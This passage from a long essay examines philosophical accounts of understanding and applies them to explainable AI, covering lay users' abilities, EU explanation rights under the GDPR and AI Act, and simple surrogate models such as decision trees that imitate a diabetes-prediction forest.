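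According to Wilkenfeld, understanding requires the ability to modify the representation, not just memorise it. This ability includes correcting small errors and applying the representation to new cases. Unlike Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, Wilkenfeld locates the ability in an individual's mind, so an external model can help a person understand but cannot be part of what understands.

### How much has to be true

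The accounts put the demand for correctness in different places:

| Account | What people work with | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| De Regt | A theory they can use to build models | The explanation must fit the observations and be consistent |
| Kuorikoski and Ylikoski | Knowledge of what depends on what, often with the help of an outside model | The what-if inferences |
| Wilkenfeld, 2013 | A mental representation they can modify | The resulting inferences or manipulations must be effective by the standards of the context |

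Kuorikoski and Ylikoski call their account factive, but in a looser sense than usual, because it requires true conclusions but not true assumptions. Schelling's model, for example, can lead a sociologist to a true conclusion about how mild preferences might produce segregation, even though it falsely treats a city as a checkerboard and assumes that people move to random addresses. De Regt goes further and says that the crucial condition for understanding is that a theory be intelligible, not that it be true, so scientists can understand things with idealized or even fictional models.

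De Regt judges understanding against what people have observed, whereas Kuorikoski and Ylikoski judge it against what would really happen. For example, Newton's theory of gravitation predicts the motions of most planets almost perfectly but gets Mercury's slightly wrong. Eighteenth-century physicists found the theory intelligible, and it fitted what they had observed, so by de Regt's standard they understood the motions of the planets. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would say that those physicists understood only what they could draw correct inferences about, and that they were wrong about the rest even before anybody noticed.

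Páez, who adapts these ideas to opaque models, sides with de Regt. He argues that Kuorikoski and Ylikoski cannot require inferences to be true, because nobody can check many of the relevant what-if statements. We accept those statements as consequences of a theory, and no amount of evidence makes a theory certain. But an inference can be true even if nobody can prove it. If we cannot check an inference, we may be unable to tell whether a person understands, though it still matters whether the inference is true. Páez's argument does show that de Regt's standard is easier to apply.

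In *MUDdy understanding*, Wilkenfeld (2015) gives accuracy a larger role than in earlier work, arguing that accurate representation and ability are two separate scales for assessing understanding. A person can do well on one and badly on the other. This seems to fit the patient with a true account she cannot use and the patient with a crude checklist that works, although it does not settle which of them understands better overall.

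### Whether the ability is just more knowledge

Khalifa thinks that none of this requires anything beyond knowledge of explanations. Kelp describes his answer to cases like the student and global warming, using the example of a student who has memorised the correct explanation of why acceleration does not depend on mass. Khalifa treats understanding as a matter of degree, so he can say that this student understands a little and would understand more if she knew further details and better explanations. On this view, the student who can also describe the greenhouse effect understands more because she knows more, and de Regt's own remedy for a student who can't, a theory of the climate, looks like more knowledge.

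The natural reply is that she could memorise the theory as well. In an example from Kelp, a drop of some substance turns blue litmus paper red, and four informants, each speaking a different language, talk to a man about it. One tells him that the drop caused the change, another that acids and only acids have this effect, a third that the drop was acidic, and a fourth that the paper turned red because the drop was acidic. The man knows all four languages but has not yet put the statements together. He knows the explanation but understands very little, and telling him more facts in more languages would not help.

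So Khalifa's answer is incomplete, but the example does not show that the missing thing is an ability. Kelp says that the man's knowledge lacks connections. On Kelp's view, a person understands something as well as possible if she knows everything about it and her beliefs rest on one another in the way that the facts support and explain one another. Ability matters only to whether we can say without qualification that someone understands, which Kelp thinks we can if she knows enough to perform whatever task the context calls for.

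Khalifa also answers Peter Lipton, proposing that knowing a good explanation is the ideal and that we can measure other kinds of understanding by how near they come to its benefits. On his view, someone who knows why bodies fall as they do must be able to rule out rival explanations, since otherwise she has only guessed well. She therefore already has what Galileo's argument provides. Kelp disagrees because a student can learn the right explanation from a trustworthy teacher and then meet a rival that seems just as plausible. She cannot dismiss the rival until somebody shows her Galileo's argument, which improves her understanding without changing the explanation she knows.

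Emily Sullivan raised a related objection in 2018, arguing that understanding is not know-how. People can know how to ride a bicycle, which is a practical ability, without knowing many facts about bicycles. If understanding were like this, it could not reduce to knowledge of facts. Sullivan accepts that understanding why something happened involves abilities such as drawing conclusions and answering questions, but she argues that ordinary knowledge involves the same kind of mental ability. Anyone who knows that Lyon is in France can answer a question about it and infer that Lyon is in Europe, and nobody thinks this takes special practical knowledge.

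Her objection is a problem for de Regt, who identifies understanding with a skill in order to separate it from knowledge. It has little effect on Ylikoski's view, which is that understanding is not a special skill but knowledge of what depends on what. Ylikoski and Khalifa both think that a person who understands has a kind of knowledge, and they differ mainly over whether she must be able to use it.

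### Skills that people have to learn

Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, takes nearly the opposite approach and makes skill central to a separate kind of understanding. He thinks earlier writers were wrong to equate this kind with abilities in general. Good eyesight is an ability, but someone with 20/20 vision does not understand more than someone with slightly weaker eyes. A radiologist who can spot a tumour in an X-ray does understand something. Stuart reserves the word "skill" for task-specific abilities like hers, which a person learns through practice and controls.

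On Stuart's definition, a person has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for her own goals, and deserves credit for gaining them. She understands the range of things she can do with the system, which Stuart calls its affordance space. In this sense, a pianist understands what a piano allows her to do. Chemists who believed in phlogiston likewise understood how to work with combustion, because they ran and measured the reactions skilfully. Strevens can still say that they did not understand why things burn.

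This division softens the dispute with explanationists, since each side may be describing a real kind of understanding. But Stuart thinks the kinds are connected. Someone who grasps an explanation must use concepts correctly and see how one fact accounts for another. Khalifa himself ties having a concept to being able to use it. Where this takes learned skill, as it usually does in science, Stuart concludes that understanding an explanation also requires some pragmatic understanding.

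The requirement that understanding deserve credit is harder to accept outside science. Stuart admits that people can learn a new traffic sign with almost no effort, and calls the result a "deviant" kind of pragmatic understanding that deserves no praise. But the purpose of explaining something to a lay person is often to save her effort. If five minutes with a clear diagram lets her answer every question that matters to her, it would be strange to rate her understanding below that of someone who struggled for a month to reach the same point. Stuart could drop this requirement and still distinguish skills from mere abilities.

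### Evidence of understanding, or understanding itself

Understanding may *consist in* the ability to draw correct inferences, in which case anyone who has the ability understands. Or it may be something else, such as well-connected knowledge or the grasp of a true explanation, and the ability is *evidence* of it. Philosophers who write about skill divide along these lines. Stuart reports that John Bengson regards skilful action as a sign of understanding, which he takes to be an intellectual grasp of a method, while Adrian Currie and Johannes Lenhard identify understanding with abilities. Stuart objects to Bengson that scientists often master a method before anyone can spell out its steps, as Poliseli found in a four-year study of ecologists.

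Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say that the ability constitutes understanding. Their main argument is that the criteria for understanding are public. We find out whether somebody understands by seeing whether she can draw the right inferences, not by looking into her mind. This is true, but it concerns how we detect understanding rather than what understanding is. A doctor can detect an infection from a patient's temperature and a blood test, but the infection is neither of these. Ylikoski's remark that we judge mental models by performance has the same limitation.

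Their own wording also varies. They write that knowledge of dependencies constitutes understanding, and shortly afterward that an ability does. Ylikoski likewise calls understanding an ability and then says that it consists of knowledge. The difference does not matter as long as the knowledge and the ability always go together. In *Understanding With Models*, Verreault-Julien classifies the account as evaluative rather than substantive, which suggests reading it as a standard for assessing understanding. Lawler similarly complains that de Regt conflates how people acquire understanding with what it consists in. De Regt's test about recognizing consequences describes how a theory's intelligibility shows itself.

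Kelp describes two cases in which someone has either the ability or the knowledge, but not both. In the first, a being knows everything, including what follows from what, but is completely passive and cannot draw inferences or make predictions. Kelp thinks that this being understands everything and that understanding therefore cannot require the ability. In the second, a woman invents a detailed story in which the Indian elephant evolved from tiny elephants at the bottom of the ocean. She can adjust the story and draw many kinds of inferences from it, but this does not improve her understanding of elephants.

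Neither case is decisive. It is unclear whether a mind that could not answer a single question could understand anything, and a defender of the ability view may deny that it does. The elephant story is false, so the woman's inferences about real elephants will mostly be wrong, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can reject the case for that reason. Kelp therefore adds a version in which the story happens to be true, so her answers are correct by luck. This version is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks that understanding is just the ability to answer correctly, because the woman has that ability and still seems only to have made a lucky guess. If the ability is only evidence of understanding, the case is not a problem, because evidence can mislead.

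The distinction also affects what a test can show. Suppose a person answers twenty what-if questions correctly. On either view her score is only evidence that she understands, because no test covers every question. If understanding is the ability itself, the score is evidence that she would answer the remaining questions correctly too. If understanding is something else, the score is evidence of whatever lies behind her answers, and we could accept that she would answer every question correctly and still doubt that she understands. The same doubt can arise about the man with the crude checklist. Those who identify understanding with the ability must say that he understands the diabetes model to the extent that his answers are right, and that the errors in the checklist matter only where they lead him to a wrong answer. Those who treat the ability as evidence can presume at first that he understands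 and change their minds when they read the checklist.

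## What a lay person must be able to do to understand a model

De Regt, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski had scientists in mind, who train for years and mostly choose what they study. A patient whom a model has labelled high-risk has no such training and didn't choose the subject. To apply their accounts of understanding to her, we have to decide which abilities she needs, how good at them she must be, and who judges. Páez reached a general answer in stages.

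### From explanation to use

In 2019 Páez proposed that explainable AI should aim for understanding rather than explanation, as philosophers of science use the term. One of his reasons, that nobody can give a true explanation of an opaque model, is doubtful, but his other reasons do not depend on it. A physics student may one day master the best explanations in the field, but nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who consults a model to become a computer scientist. A designer therefore has to start from what a particular user knows and wants. Páez also thought that explanation and trust are not simply correlated. Trusting a model involves deciding to act on its output, and two patients with the same information about the same reliable model can reasonably decide differently if one has more to lose from a mistake.

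At that stage, most of Páez's conditions were about the tool, a simple stand-in for an opaque model. The stand-in had to match the model closely enough, its limits had to be clear, and its intended users had to be able to understand it. He gave the example of a subway map, which distorts distances and the routes of tunnels but must have the right lines, stations and intersections. He also complained that researchers had neglected how long people need to understand a stand-in. None of the methods in a 2018 survey of the field came with a real experiment on this.

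In his 2024 paper on toy surrogate models, Páez focuses more on the person and calls understanding "a pragmatic achievement based on the successful use of the target model", where the target is the opaque model. Use includes repairing a system, improving it, profiting from it and gaming it. On this view, a loan applicant who has worked out how to game the lender's model has shown that she understands it.

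### Two conditions on the person

Páez sets two conditions for understanding a model as a whole. The person must grasp how the model turns inputs into outputs, which means recognizing its main features and identifying the function that maps them to the output. She must also be able to match the inputs, the outputs and the function to things and processes she recognizes in the world. She can do this with expert theories or with everyday beliefs, which Páez calls folk theories.

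Suppose a patient receives a diagram in which all the names are missing. Its rule is that the output is 1 if column 212 is 1 and column 9 is above 50. With practice she could predict outputs from it very well, so she would grasp the mapping. But she would not know that column 212 records smoking, column 9 is her age, or 1 means a high risk of diabetes, so she could not use the diagram to decide anything. Another patient may know what smoking, age and diabetes are but have no idea how the forest relates them.

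Páez says that the person must "understand" how the model maps inputs to outputs, but "understand" is the word he set out to analyse, and he had criticized computer scientists for much the same thing. He mostly fixes this by adding a test of whether she grasps how specific combinations of inputs influence the output. It is also too much to ask that she identify the function f, since the model would not be opaque to a lay person who could do that. With a simple stand-in she learns a simpler function f′, so the condition must mean that she knows roughly how f behaves in the respects that matter to her. Páez does not say how rough her knowledge may be. He requires only that the stand-in approximate the model's performance "to a reasonable degree" and that developers test it with users.

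Requiring a person to match the model to the world is risky, because folk theories can be false. Suppose the forest associates a blood-pressure drug with high risk only because doctors often prescribe it to people who are already unwell. A patient who believes that drugs cause side effects might match every part of the model to something familiar and reach the dangerous conclusion that she should stop taking the drug. Páez acknowledges that a toy surrogate provides correlations and that knowledge of causes has to come from elsewhere. His condition would be safer if it also required the person to know that the surrogate doesn't show causes.

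### Six kinds of ability

Páez's conditions apply to anyone who wants to understand a whole model. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) divides understanding more finely, into six groups of abilities drawn from philosophy, psychology, education, AI research and the study of how people work with machines. Its main example is a company where an AI system ranks job applicants and a hiring manager decides whom to interview.

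| Ability | In the hiring case | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing what an output refers to | The manager sees that an applicant called April is ranked tenth | Seldom: most studies recruit people who have this ability or prepare them beforehand |
| Assessing whether an output, or the system, is adequate | April can tell whether her sex counted against her | People choose between classifiers that are equally accurate but work differently |
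| Predicting what the system will do | A careers consultant can tell that the system will rank April highly | People say how a model will classify cases they have not seen |
| Intervening to get a result | April adds information that raises her rank | People say which values would have to change for a decision tree to give another label |
| Explaining an output or the system | The manager tells April why she was rejected | People find the source of a classifier's mistakes |
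| Designing a system that meets given demands | A developer builds a fair ranking system from scratch | Speith and colleagues know of no experiment |

Predicting a model's output is easy to confuse with intervening to change it. A person predicts by working out the label f(x) for a given record x. To intervene, she has to find a changed record x′ for which f(x′) is the label she wants. This is usually harder because she has to find out which of many possible changes to x would produce that label.

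Speith and colleagues arrange the abilities in a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom and designing at the top, but they intend the order only as a rough guide to difficulty. For example, someone who knows how a system reached a result may not know enough about the subject to judge whether the result was appropriate. Speith and colleagues think an explanation should give people the ability their purpose requires, rather than the highest one they could reach. Lay people will hardly ever need the ability to design.

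Speith and colleagues prefer abilities to mental representations largely because researchers can observe abilities. To the objection that people can pass a test without understanding, they answer that parroting an explanation is not really explaining, that a lucky guess is not really predicting, and that a careful experimenter can detect both. The experimenter can ask people to put the explanation in their own words or to predict the output in a range of altered cases. Speith and colleagues also exclude people's own reports of how well they understand.

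Guessing is a serious worry when a model has only two labels. Suppose a clinic asks a patient about ten altered records and requires eight right answers to pass. Someone who tosses a coin for each answer will pass about one time in 18. With twenty records and a pass mark of sixteen, that falls to about one time in 170. But a person who always answers "low risk" would pass either test if four-fifths of the records were low-risk, so the clinic also has to balance the two labels.

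### Fairness and trust

People usually want to understand a model for the sake of something else, such as fairness. Speith and colleagues distinguish between a system being fair and someone knowing whether it is, and think understanding contributes mainly to that knowledge. When the company rejects April, she needs to be able to assess whether protected traits influenced the result. Sam, an outside auditor, has to find out whether the system treats groups of applicants fairly overall. To do this, he must assess statistics about its behaviour and predict that it will keep behaving the same way. If he finds that it is unfair, a developer has to intervene to change it.

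They think it is still unclear whether explanations lead people to trust systems to the right degree, and that it is ethically better to raise trust only by helping people judge whether a system deserves it. Understanding may well reduce trust. The diabetes forest was a poor predictor, so a patient would be wrong to rely on it more after seeing a neat diagram.

The philosopher Krishnan argued in 2020 that we don't need to understand a system to make it fair, and should work on fairness directly. Speith and colleagues reply that the same abilities are useful for many aims, and that even when a system is fair, people may need to know that it is. The reply is more convincing for April than for Sam. Sam can learn a good deal about fairness by counting how many applicants from each group succeed, without knowing how the system ranks anyone, but April couldn't learn from that count what happened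 in her own case.

Krishnan also regards abilities as a consequence of interpretability, not as interpretability itself. Speith and colleagues largely accept that abilities are likewise a consequence of understanding, because they want a useful working notion and do not claim to define understanding. Someone who thinks understanding requires a true explanation can therefore use their list of abilities as a set of tests.

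### The patient, the doctor and the auditor

Different people need different abilities to understand the diabetes forest. The test questions below are illustrations, and the right answer to each depends on what the forest does.

| Person | Purpose | Ability needed | A question that would test it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | To decide which habits to change and how seriously to take the label | Predicting the label for altered versions of her record, and finding changes that would alter it | "If your record showed no smoking but was otherwise the same, would you still be labelled high risk?" | She expects a new label when the forest would repeat the old one, or takes a new label as proof that she is healthier |
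| Doctor | To make a sound recommendation and justify it | Assessing single outputs, and explaining them to the patient | "The forest labels these three patients low risk. Which of them would you send for a blood test anyway?" | He trusts a low-risk label for a patient whose record is nearly empty because she never sees a doctor |
| Auditor | To find out whether the forest is lawful and safe | Assessing and predicting its behaviour across groups of patients | "For which groups does the forest most often miss people who have diabetes?" | She approves the forest because no feature is called "ethnicity", although other features stand in for it |

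A person's role does not settle which row she belongs in. Suresh and colleagues list aims such as acting on an output, justifying an action and contesting a decision, and point out that people in different roles can share them. A lawyer or activist, for instance, may want to contest a decision about somebody else. A patient may find an error in the model that its developers missed, because she knows her own life better than they do. Showing that a prediction was unreliable helps a doctor decide whether to act on the label and helps a patient challenge it.

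### Who sets the standard

Páez follows de Regt in rejecting a single benchmark for understanding, and he holds that what counts as sufficient depends on the user's needs. An obvious objection is that this makes understanding too easy to achieve. According to Speith and colleagues, the manager who sees that April is ranked tenth has a limited understanding, which is enough to follow the system's recommendations "even if nothing else about the system is known". By the same reasoning, a patient who can read the words "high risk" understands enough if her only purpose is to do as she is told. A company could then meet any demand that its customers understand a model by assigning them a purpose that requires little understanding.

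*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes the correct answer to a question from an answer that is good for a given audience. It argues that the field needs good answers because users gain nothing from an answer they can't follow. It is then difficult to keep "good" from meaning whatever pleases the audience. Páez also wants to avoid this, and in 2019 he rejected well-known pragmatic theories of explanation because he thought they lacked any objectivity.

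Part of the objection has a good answer. A person's purpose determines which questions she must be able to answer, but whether her answers are right depends on the model. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding 2026), a paper on software design, makes the same distinction. It holds that how much understanding is adequate depends on the person, what she wants to understand and her purpose, but that the truth does not depend on her preferences. The patient who can only read her label also fails both of Páez's conditions, since she understands an output but not the model. Explanationists such as Khalifa also let context set the threshold for understanding.

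Someone must still choose the purpose. A company that builds or uses a model has an interest in choosing an easy one. The person affected has a better claim to choose, but she may not know what kind of information would help her. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that only some kinds of explanation can close a given gap in someone's understanding, and that users cannot reliably tell which. A patient who asks "Why me?" may want to lower her risk, check for a mistake or learn about diabetes. Telling her what would have changed the label would help her lower her risk, but a more general account of the model might be better for learning about the disease. Vlases and Morrison propose that a chatbot translate the patient's question into a suitable request. They have not tested their assumption about how badly users choose, and they call for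 studies to do so.

If they are right, a patient's satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation is good, because she may have received an answer to a different question. She should still make the final decision about her purpose. Deciding which abilities serve that purpose requires someone who knows the model, and someone with no stake in the result is best placed to test for them.

### Writing the requirement down

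Zhu and colleagues want designers to write an "understanding requirement" for a system in advance. It specifies who should understand what, how deeply, and for what purpose. It also states what help they may use, what would count as evidence of success, how much time and money are available, and who may revise the requirement. If there is a test, the assessor agrees on the criteria beforehand.

A requirement for the diabetes forest might be that an adult with no medical or technical training, looking at the clinic's one-page diagram, can correctly predict the forest's label for at least 16 of 20 altered versions of her record. The forest would label 10 of the 20 high risk. A nurse who had no part in designing the diagram would mark the answers against the forest's outputs. The clinic would test a sample of willing patients, and repeat the test with other patients whenever the developers retrain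 the forest.

Such a requirement exposes choices that "understandable to the patient" would hide. This patient is allowed to look at the diagram during the test, so the test doesn't show whether she could manage without it a month later. Zhu and colleagues warn that immediate performance differs from lasting learning and that people can rehearse answers. The example also tests predictions about her own record but not whether she could spot a wrong diagnosis code in it, so a clinic that cared about this would have to add a task.

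Zhu and colleagues define understanding as a "sufficiently accurate and connected grasp" of a subject and treat performance as evidence of it. Their procedure would work just as well for someone who thinks understanding is the ability to perform. But they have tried it only on two hypothetical cases, an energy technology and a public investment decision, so it is not yet known whether people understand systems better when designers use it to write requirements.

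### What European law requires

European law contains a standard for lay people. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision about them that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A patient may therefore lack this right if her doctor considers the forest's label but decides for himself.

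The EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) interprets this phrase. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and gave her a score that suggested very good credit. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

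That court's expert thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule over a year. With these she could check whether the agency had told her the truth. The EU Court of Justice took a different view of what makes information meaningful. It compared the language versions of the GDPR and found that the Dutch and Portuguese words emphasize usefulness, the Spanish and Polish words emphasize importance, and the English and German words can also mean that the information is easy to understand. It treated these meanings as complementary.

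The judges then derived the standard from CK's right to express her point of view and contest the decision, which she cannot fully use unless she can understand the reasons for it. She is therefore entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The EU Court of Justice said in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

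This standard combines elements of both philosophical views. It is pragmatic because it depends on what CK needs in order to do something, so the full listing that Erasmus and colleagues regard as an explanation would not be enough, even if it were true. But the explanation must also be true, because it has to describe the procedure "actually applied". A neat account that misrepresents the procedure would therefore fail too. It is less clear how the court would treat a simplified account that is false in some details but would still let CK make a good challenge.

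The law can also separate understanding an explanation from checking it. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that thinks the information includes a trade secret must tell an authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. Someone other than CK could therefore examine the formula, while she receives an explanation she can use.

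Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives a person the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organization bases the decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require the decision to be solely automated. But it covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes credit scoring and hiring. A diabetes classifier would more likely fall under Annex I as a medical device, in which case Article 86 would not help the patient.

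Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation the EU published in July 2026, keeps that general date and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in another chapter. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. For systems in Annex III, these take effect on 2 December 2027. Until then, an organization might argue that no system counts as high-risk and that nobody can use the right.

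These rights cover what a company must tell people, but the company does not have to test whether they have understood it. The AI Act originally required organizations to do their best to ensure that people who operate AI systems, such as the doctor's staff, had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since the amendment, organizations only have to support the development of that literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

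## Simple models that stand in for opaque ones

The diabetes forest has too many trees to fit on the clinic's one-page diagram, so the diagram has to show a smaller model that gives most patients the same label. Computer scientists call a model that imitates another a surrogate, and Páez calls it a toy surrogate if a lay person can follow it, as she might follow a short decision tree or a checklist. The surrogate M should give most patients x the same label as the opaque model f, which is written M(x) ≈ f(x).

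### Building a surrogate

The shortest way to build a surrogate takes a few lines of code. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying decision trees, trains a neural network on real data, uses the network to label the same data, and then fits a tree with at most three questions on any path to those labels. The tree is a surrogate because it is fitted to the network's labels. A tree fitted to patients' real diagnoses instead of the forest's labels would be a model of diabetes rather than of the forest.

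Bastani and colleagues used a longer procedure for the diabetes forest:

1. From the training records, estimate how common each value of each feature is and which values tend to occur together.
2. Draw imaginary patients from this estimate and run the forest on them to get their labels.
3. Find the yes-or-no question that best separates the patients labelled high risk from those labelled low risk. This becomes the top of the tree.
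4. Do the same within each branch, drawing new imaginary patients who would reach it, until the tree has the desired size.
5. Run the tree and the forest on real patients whose records played no part in the first four steps, and measure how well the labels match.

The imaginary patients make up for a shortage of data. The training set was small, so after a few questions hardly any real patients remain on a branch, and the choice of the next question would depend on chance. But the forest can label any number of imaginary patients, and Bastani and colleagues drew 1,000 each time they chose a question.

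The algorithm compares questions using a measure called Gini impurity. If the forest labels a share p of a group high risk, the group's impurity is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². An evenly divided group scores 0.5, and a group with only one label scores 0. Suppose a question splits an evenly divided group into two halves, one 90% high risk and the other 10%. Each half has an impurity of 0.18, so the question lowers the impurity by 0.32. The algorithm picks the question that lowers it the most.

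Bastani and colleagues proved that, as the number of imaginary patients grows, the tree converges on the one that this procedure would build with unlimited data. Using more patients therefore reduces the effect of chance, but the tree may still differ from the forest because a small tree may be unable to reproduce everything the forest does. The procedure also never revises an early question that turns out badly. Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that practical methods therefore mostly take shortcuts, although faster computers have led researchers to develop exact algorithms.

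### Fidelity and accuracy

The last step measures fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the model. For N fresh patients it is

fidelity = (number of patients with M(x) = f(x)) / N.

Accuracy about the world has the same form, but with the patient's true condition in place of f(x). A surrogate can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A companion paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), reports both measures for several models as F1 scores. One neural network, which identified the origin of wines, scored 0.795 against the wines' true origins. The tree that imitated it matched the network closely, scoring 0.913 against it, but scored only 0.755 against the true origins.

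The diabetes forest was a much poorer predictor, and a faithful tree would reproduce its mistakes.

If an opaque model labels most people "low risk", a surrogate that gives everyone that label can have high fidelity and still be useless, just as a patient could pass a test by always answering "low risk". The surrogate's F1 score for the high-risk label would be zero, so that score is worth reporting too.

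### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a clinic draws a tree with two questions. The tree labels patients aged 50 or under "low risk". It labels patients over 50 "high risk" if their record shows high cholesterol and "low risk" if it does not. The clinic tests the tree on 1,000 new patients, and the tree gives the same label as the forest for 900 of them.

One hundred of these patients have hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid gland, and the tree agrees with the forest on only 55 of them, hardly better than tossing a coin. For the other 900 patients it agrees on 845, or 94%. Suppose the difference arises because the forest labels everyone over 50 with hypothyroidism high risk, whatever their cholesterol. The patients with hypothyroidism then look like this:

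| Patients with hypothyroidism | Number | Label now: tree / forest | Label if the cholesterol entry were reversed: tree / forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50, high cholesterol | 30 | High / high | Low / high |
| Over 50, normal cholesterol | 45 | Low / high | High / high |
| 50 or under | 25 | Low / low | Low / low |

Ana is 58 and has high cholesterol and a healthy thyroid. She reads the tree and infers that the forest would label her low risk if her cholesterol were normal. She is probably right, since the forest mostly follows the tree's two questions for people like her. Rosa is also 58 with high cholesterol, but she has hypothyroidism. She draws the same inference, but she is wrong because the forest would still label her high risk.

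Rosa gets no warning of this, because the tree and the forest agree about her actual record, and her case therefore counts towards the tree's fidelity. A woman of the same age with hypothyroidism and normal cholesterol is in some ways better off, because she can see that the tree does not fit her. It puts her at low risk, but her doctor has told her that the forest labelled her high risk.

The tree gives the right label for 55 of the 100 patients with hypothyroidism. But it gives the right answer for only 25 if they ask whether reversing the cholesterol entry would change their label. This lower accuracy matters a good deal for the pragmatic account of understanding, which is about such inferences. Fidelity on real records does not directly measure how well the tree supports them. The clinic could measure this by reversing the cholesterol entry in each test record and checking whether each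 model's label changes.

The clinic could also repair the tree by adding a third question, about hypothyroidism, for patients over 50 with normal cholesterol. The tree would then agree with the forest on 945 patients and give Rosa the right answer. Or the clinic could keep two questions and print a warning that the diagram does not apply to people with hypothyroidism. That would leave a tree with 94% fidelity for 90% of patients. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes this trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, the range of cases it is meant for. Reducing coverage makes it easier for a surrogate to be both simple and faithful. Local methods reduce coverage the most, by imitating the model only around a single case.

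*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures two qualities of local surrogates besides fidelity. Stability is robustness to the randomness in the procedure, and regularity means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. Both would matter to the clinic. A patient who returns a year older and is shown a completely different diagram may reasonably doubt the earlier one.

### Three examples, one surrogate

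Páez illustrates toy surrogates with three published models: the diabetes tree, a checklist for bail decisions and a list of rules for predicting strokes. Only the diabetes tree imitates an opaque model.

Bastani and colleagues graph the fidelity of their diabetes trees but don't state the values. At every size, their trees imitated the forest better than trees from two older methods. They then tested whether people could read a tree of 31 nodes (its questions and final labels), and compared it with a shorter rule list that also imitated the forest. Participants did at least as well with the tree as with the list. On a question that required them to work out which part of the model applied to certain patients, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list. A rule in the list applies only if none of the earlier ones did, and many people lost track of this.

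All 46 participants were graduate students with a background in machine learning. This suited Bastani and colleagues, who wanted to help data scientists. But Páez wants developers to test toy surrogates with users, and this study included no patients. If a third of such students misread a rule list, patients may well find one harder to understand.

Bastani and colleagues also checked whether conclusions read correctly from the tree also held for the forest. They used four questions, such as whether quitting smoking would lower the predicted risk of smokers above a certain age. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four questions, and the rule list's matched on three. The questions were about group averages, so an answer could be right for the group but wrong for someone like Rosa.

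The tree also classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had a fungal nail infection or one of several other unrelated complaints. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes. The tree was faithful here, because the pattern was present in the forest, but a patient who took the pattern as medical information would conclude that nail fungus protects against diabetes.

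In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) applied a three-step method to the decision whether to release a defendant before trial without bail: *select* a few features, *regress* (fit a standard statistical model that gives each feature a weight), and *round* the weights to whole numbers. They chose the two features themselves, age and past failures to appear in court. A defendant aged 18 to 20 gets 8 points, and one aged 31 to 50 gets 2. One missed court date adds 6. If the court releases everyone below 10.5 points, a 19-year-old who has missed one date scores 14 and has to post bail, while a 40-year-old with the same history scores 8 and is released without bail.

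Jung and colleagues estimated that this rule would release 84% of defendants, compared with the 69% whom judges released, while the share who fail to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest with 64 features did about equally well. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so these figures depend partly on a statistical estimate. When Jung and colleagues allowed for a hidden factor that could double the odds of release and double or halve the odds of failing to appear, the estimates typically changed by about half a percentage point.

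The stroke model comes from Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*. They used the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, 14% of whom had a stroke within a year. Their program first collected conditions that applied to at least a tenth of the patients, then searched for short, ordered lists of these conditions that predicted stroke accurately. In one resulting list, a patient over 60 who is paralysed on one side has a 58.9% risk of stroke. If that does not apply, a patient with a cerebrovascular disorder, which indicates an earlier stroke, has a 47.8% risk. Patients who meet neither of these conditions nor any of the next three have a risk of 4.6% if aged 70 or under and 8.7% if older.

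Letham and colleagues compared models by their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had a stroke above a random patient who did not. The rule lists scored 0.756 on average, compared with 0.774 for a random forest and 0.721 for CHADS₂, a points score that doctors already used.

| Simple model | What it was fitted to | Role of the random forest | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes tree (Bastani and colleagues) | The forest's labels | The model to imitate | Surrogate |
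| Bail checklist (Jung and colleagues) | Whether released defendants came to court | A rival for comparison | Replacement |
| Stroke rule list (Letham and colleagues) | Whether patients had a stroke | A rival for comparison | Replacement |

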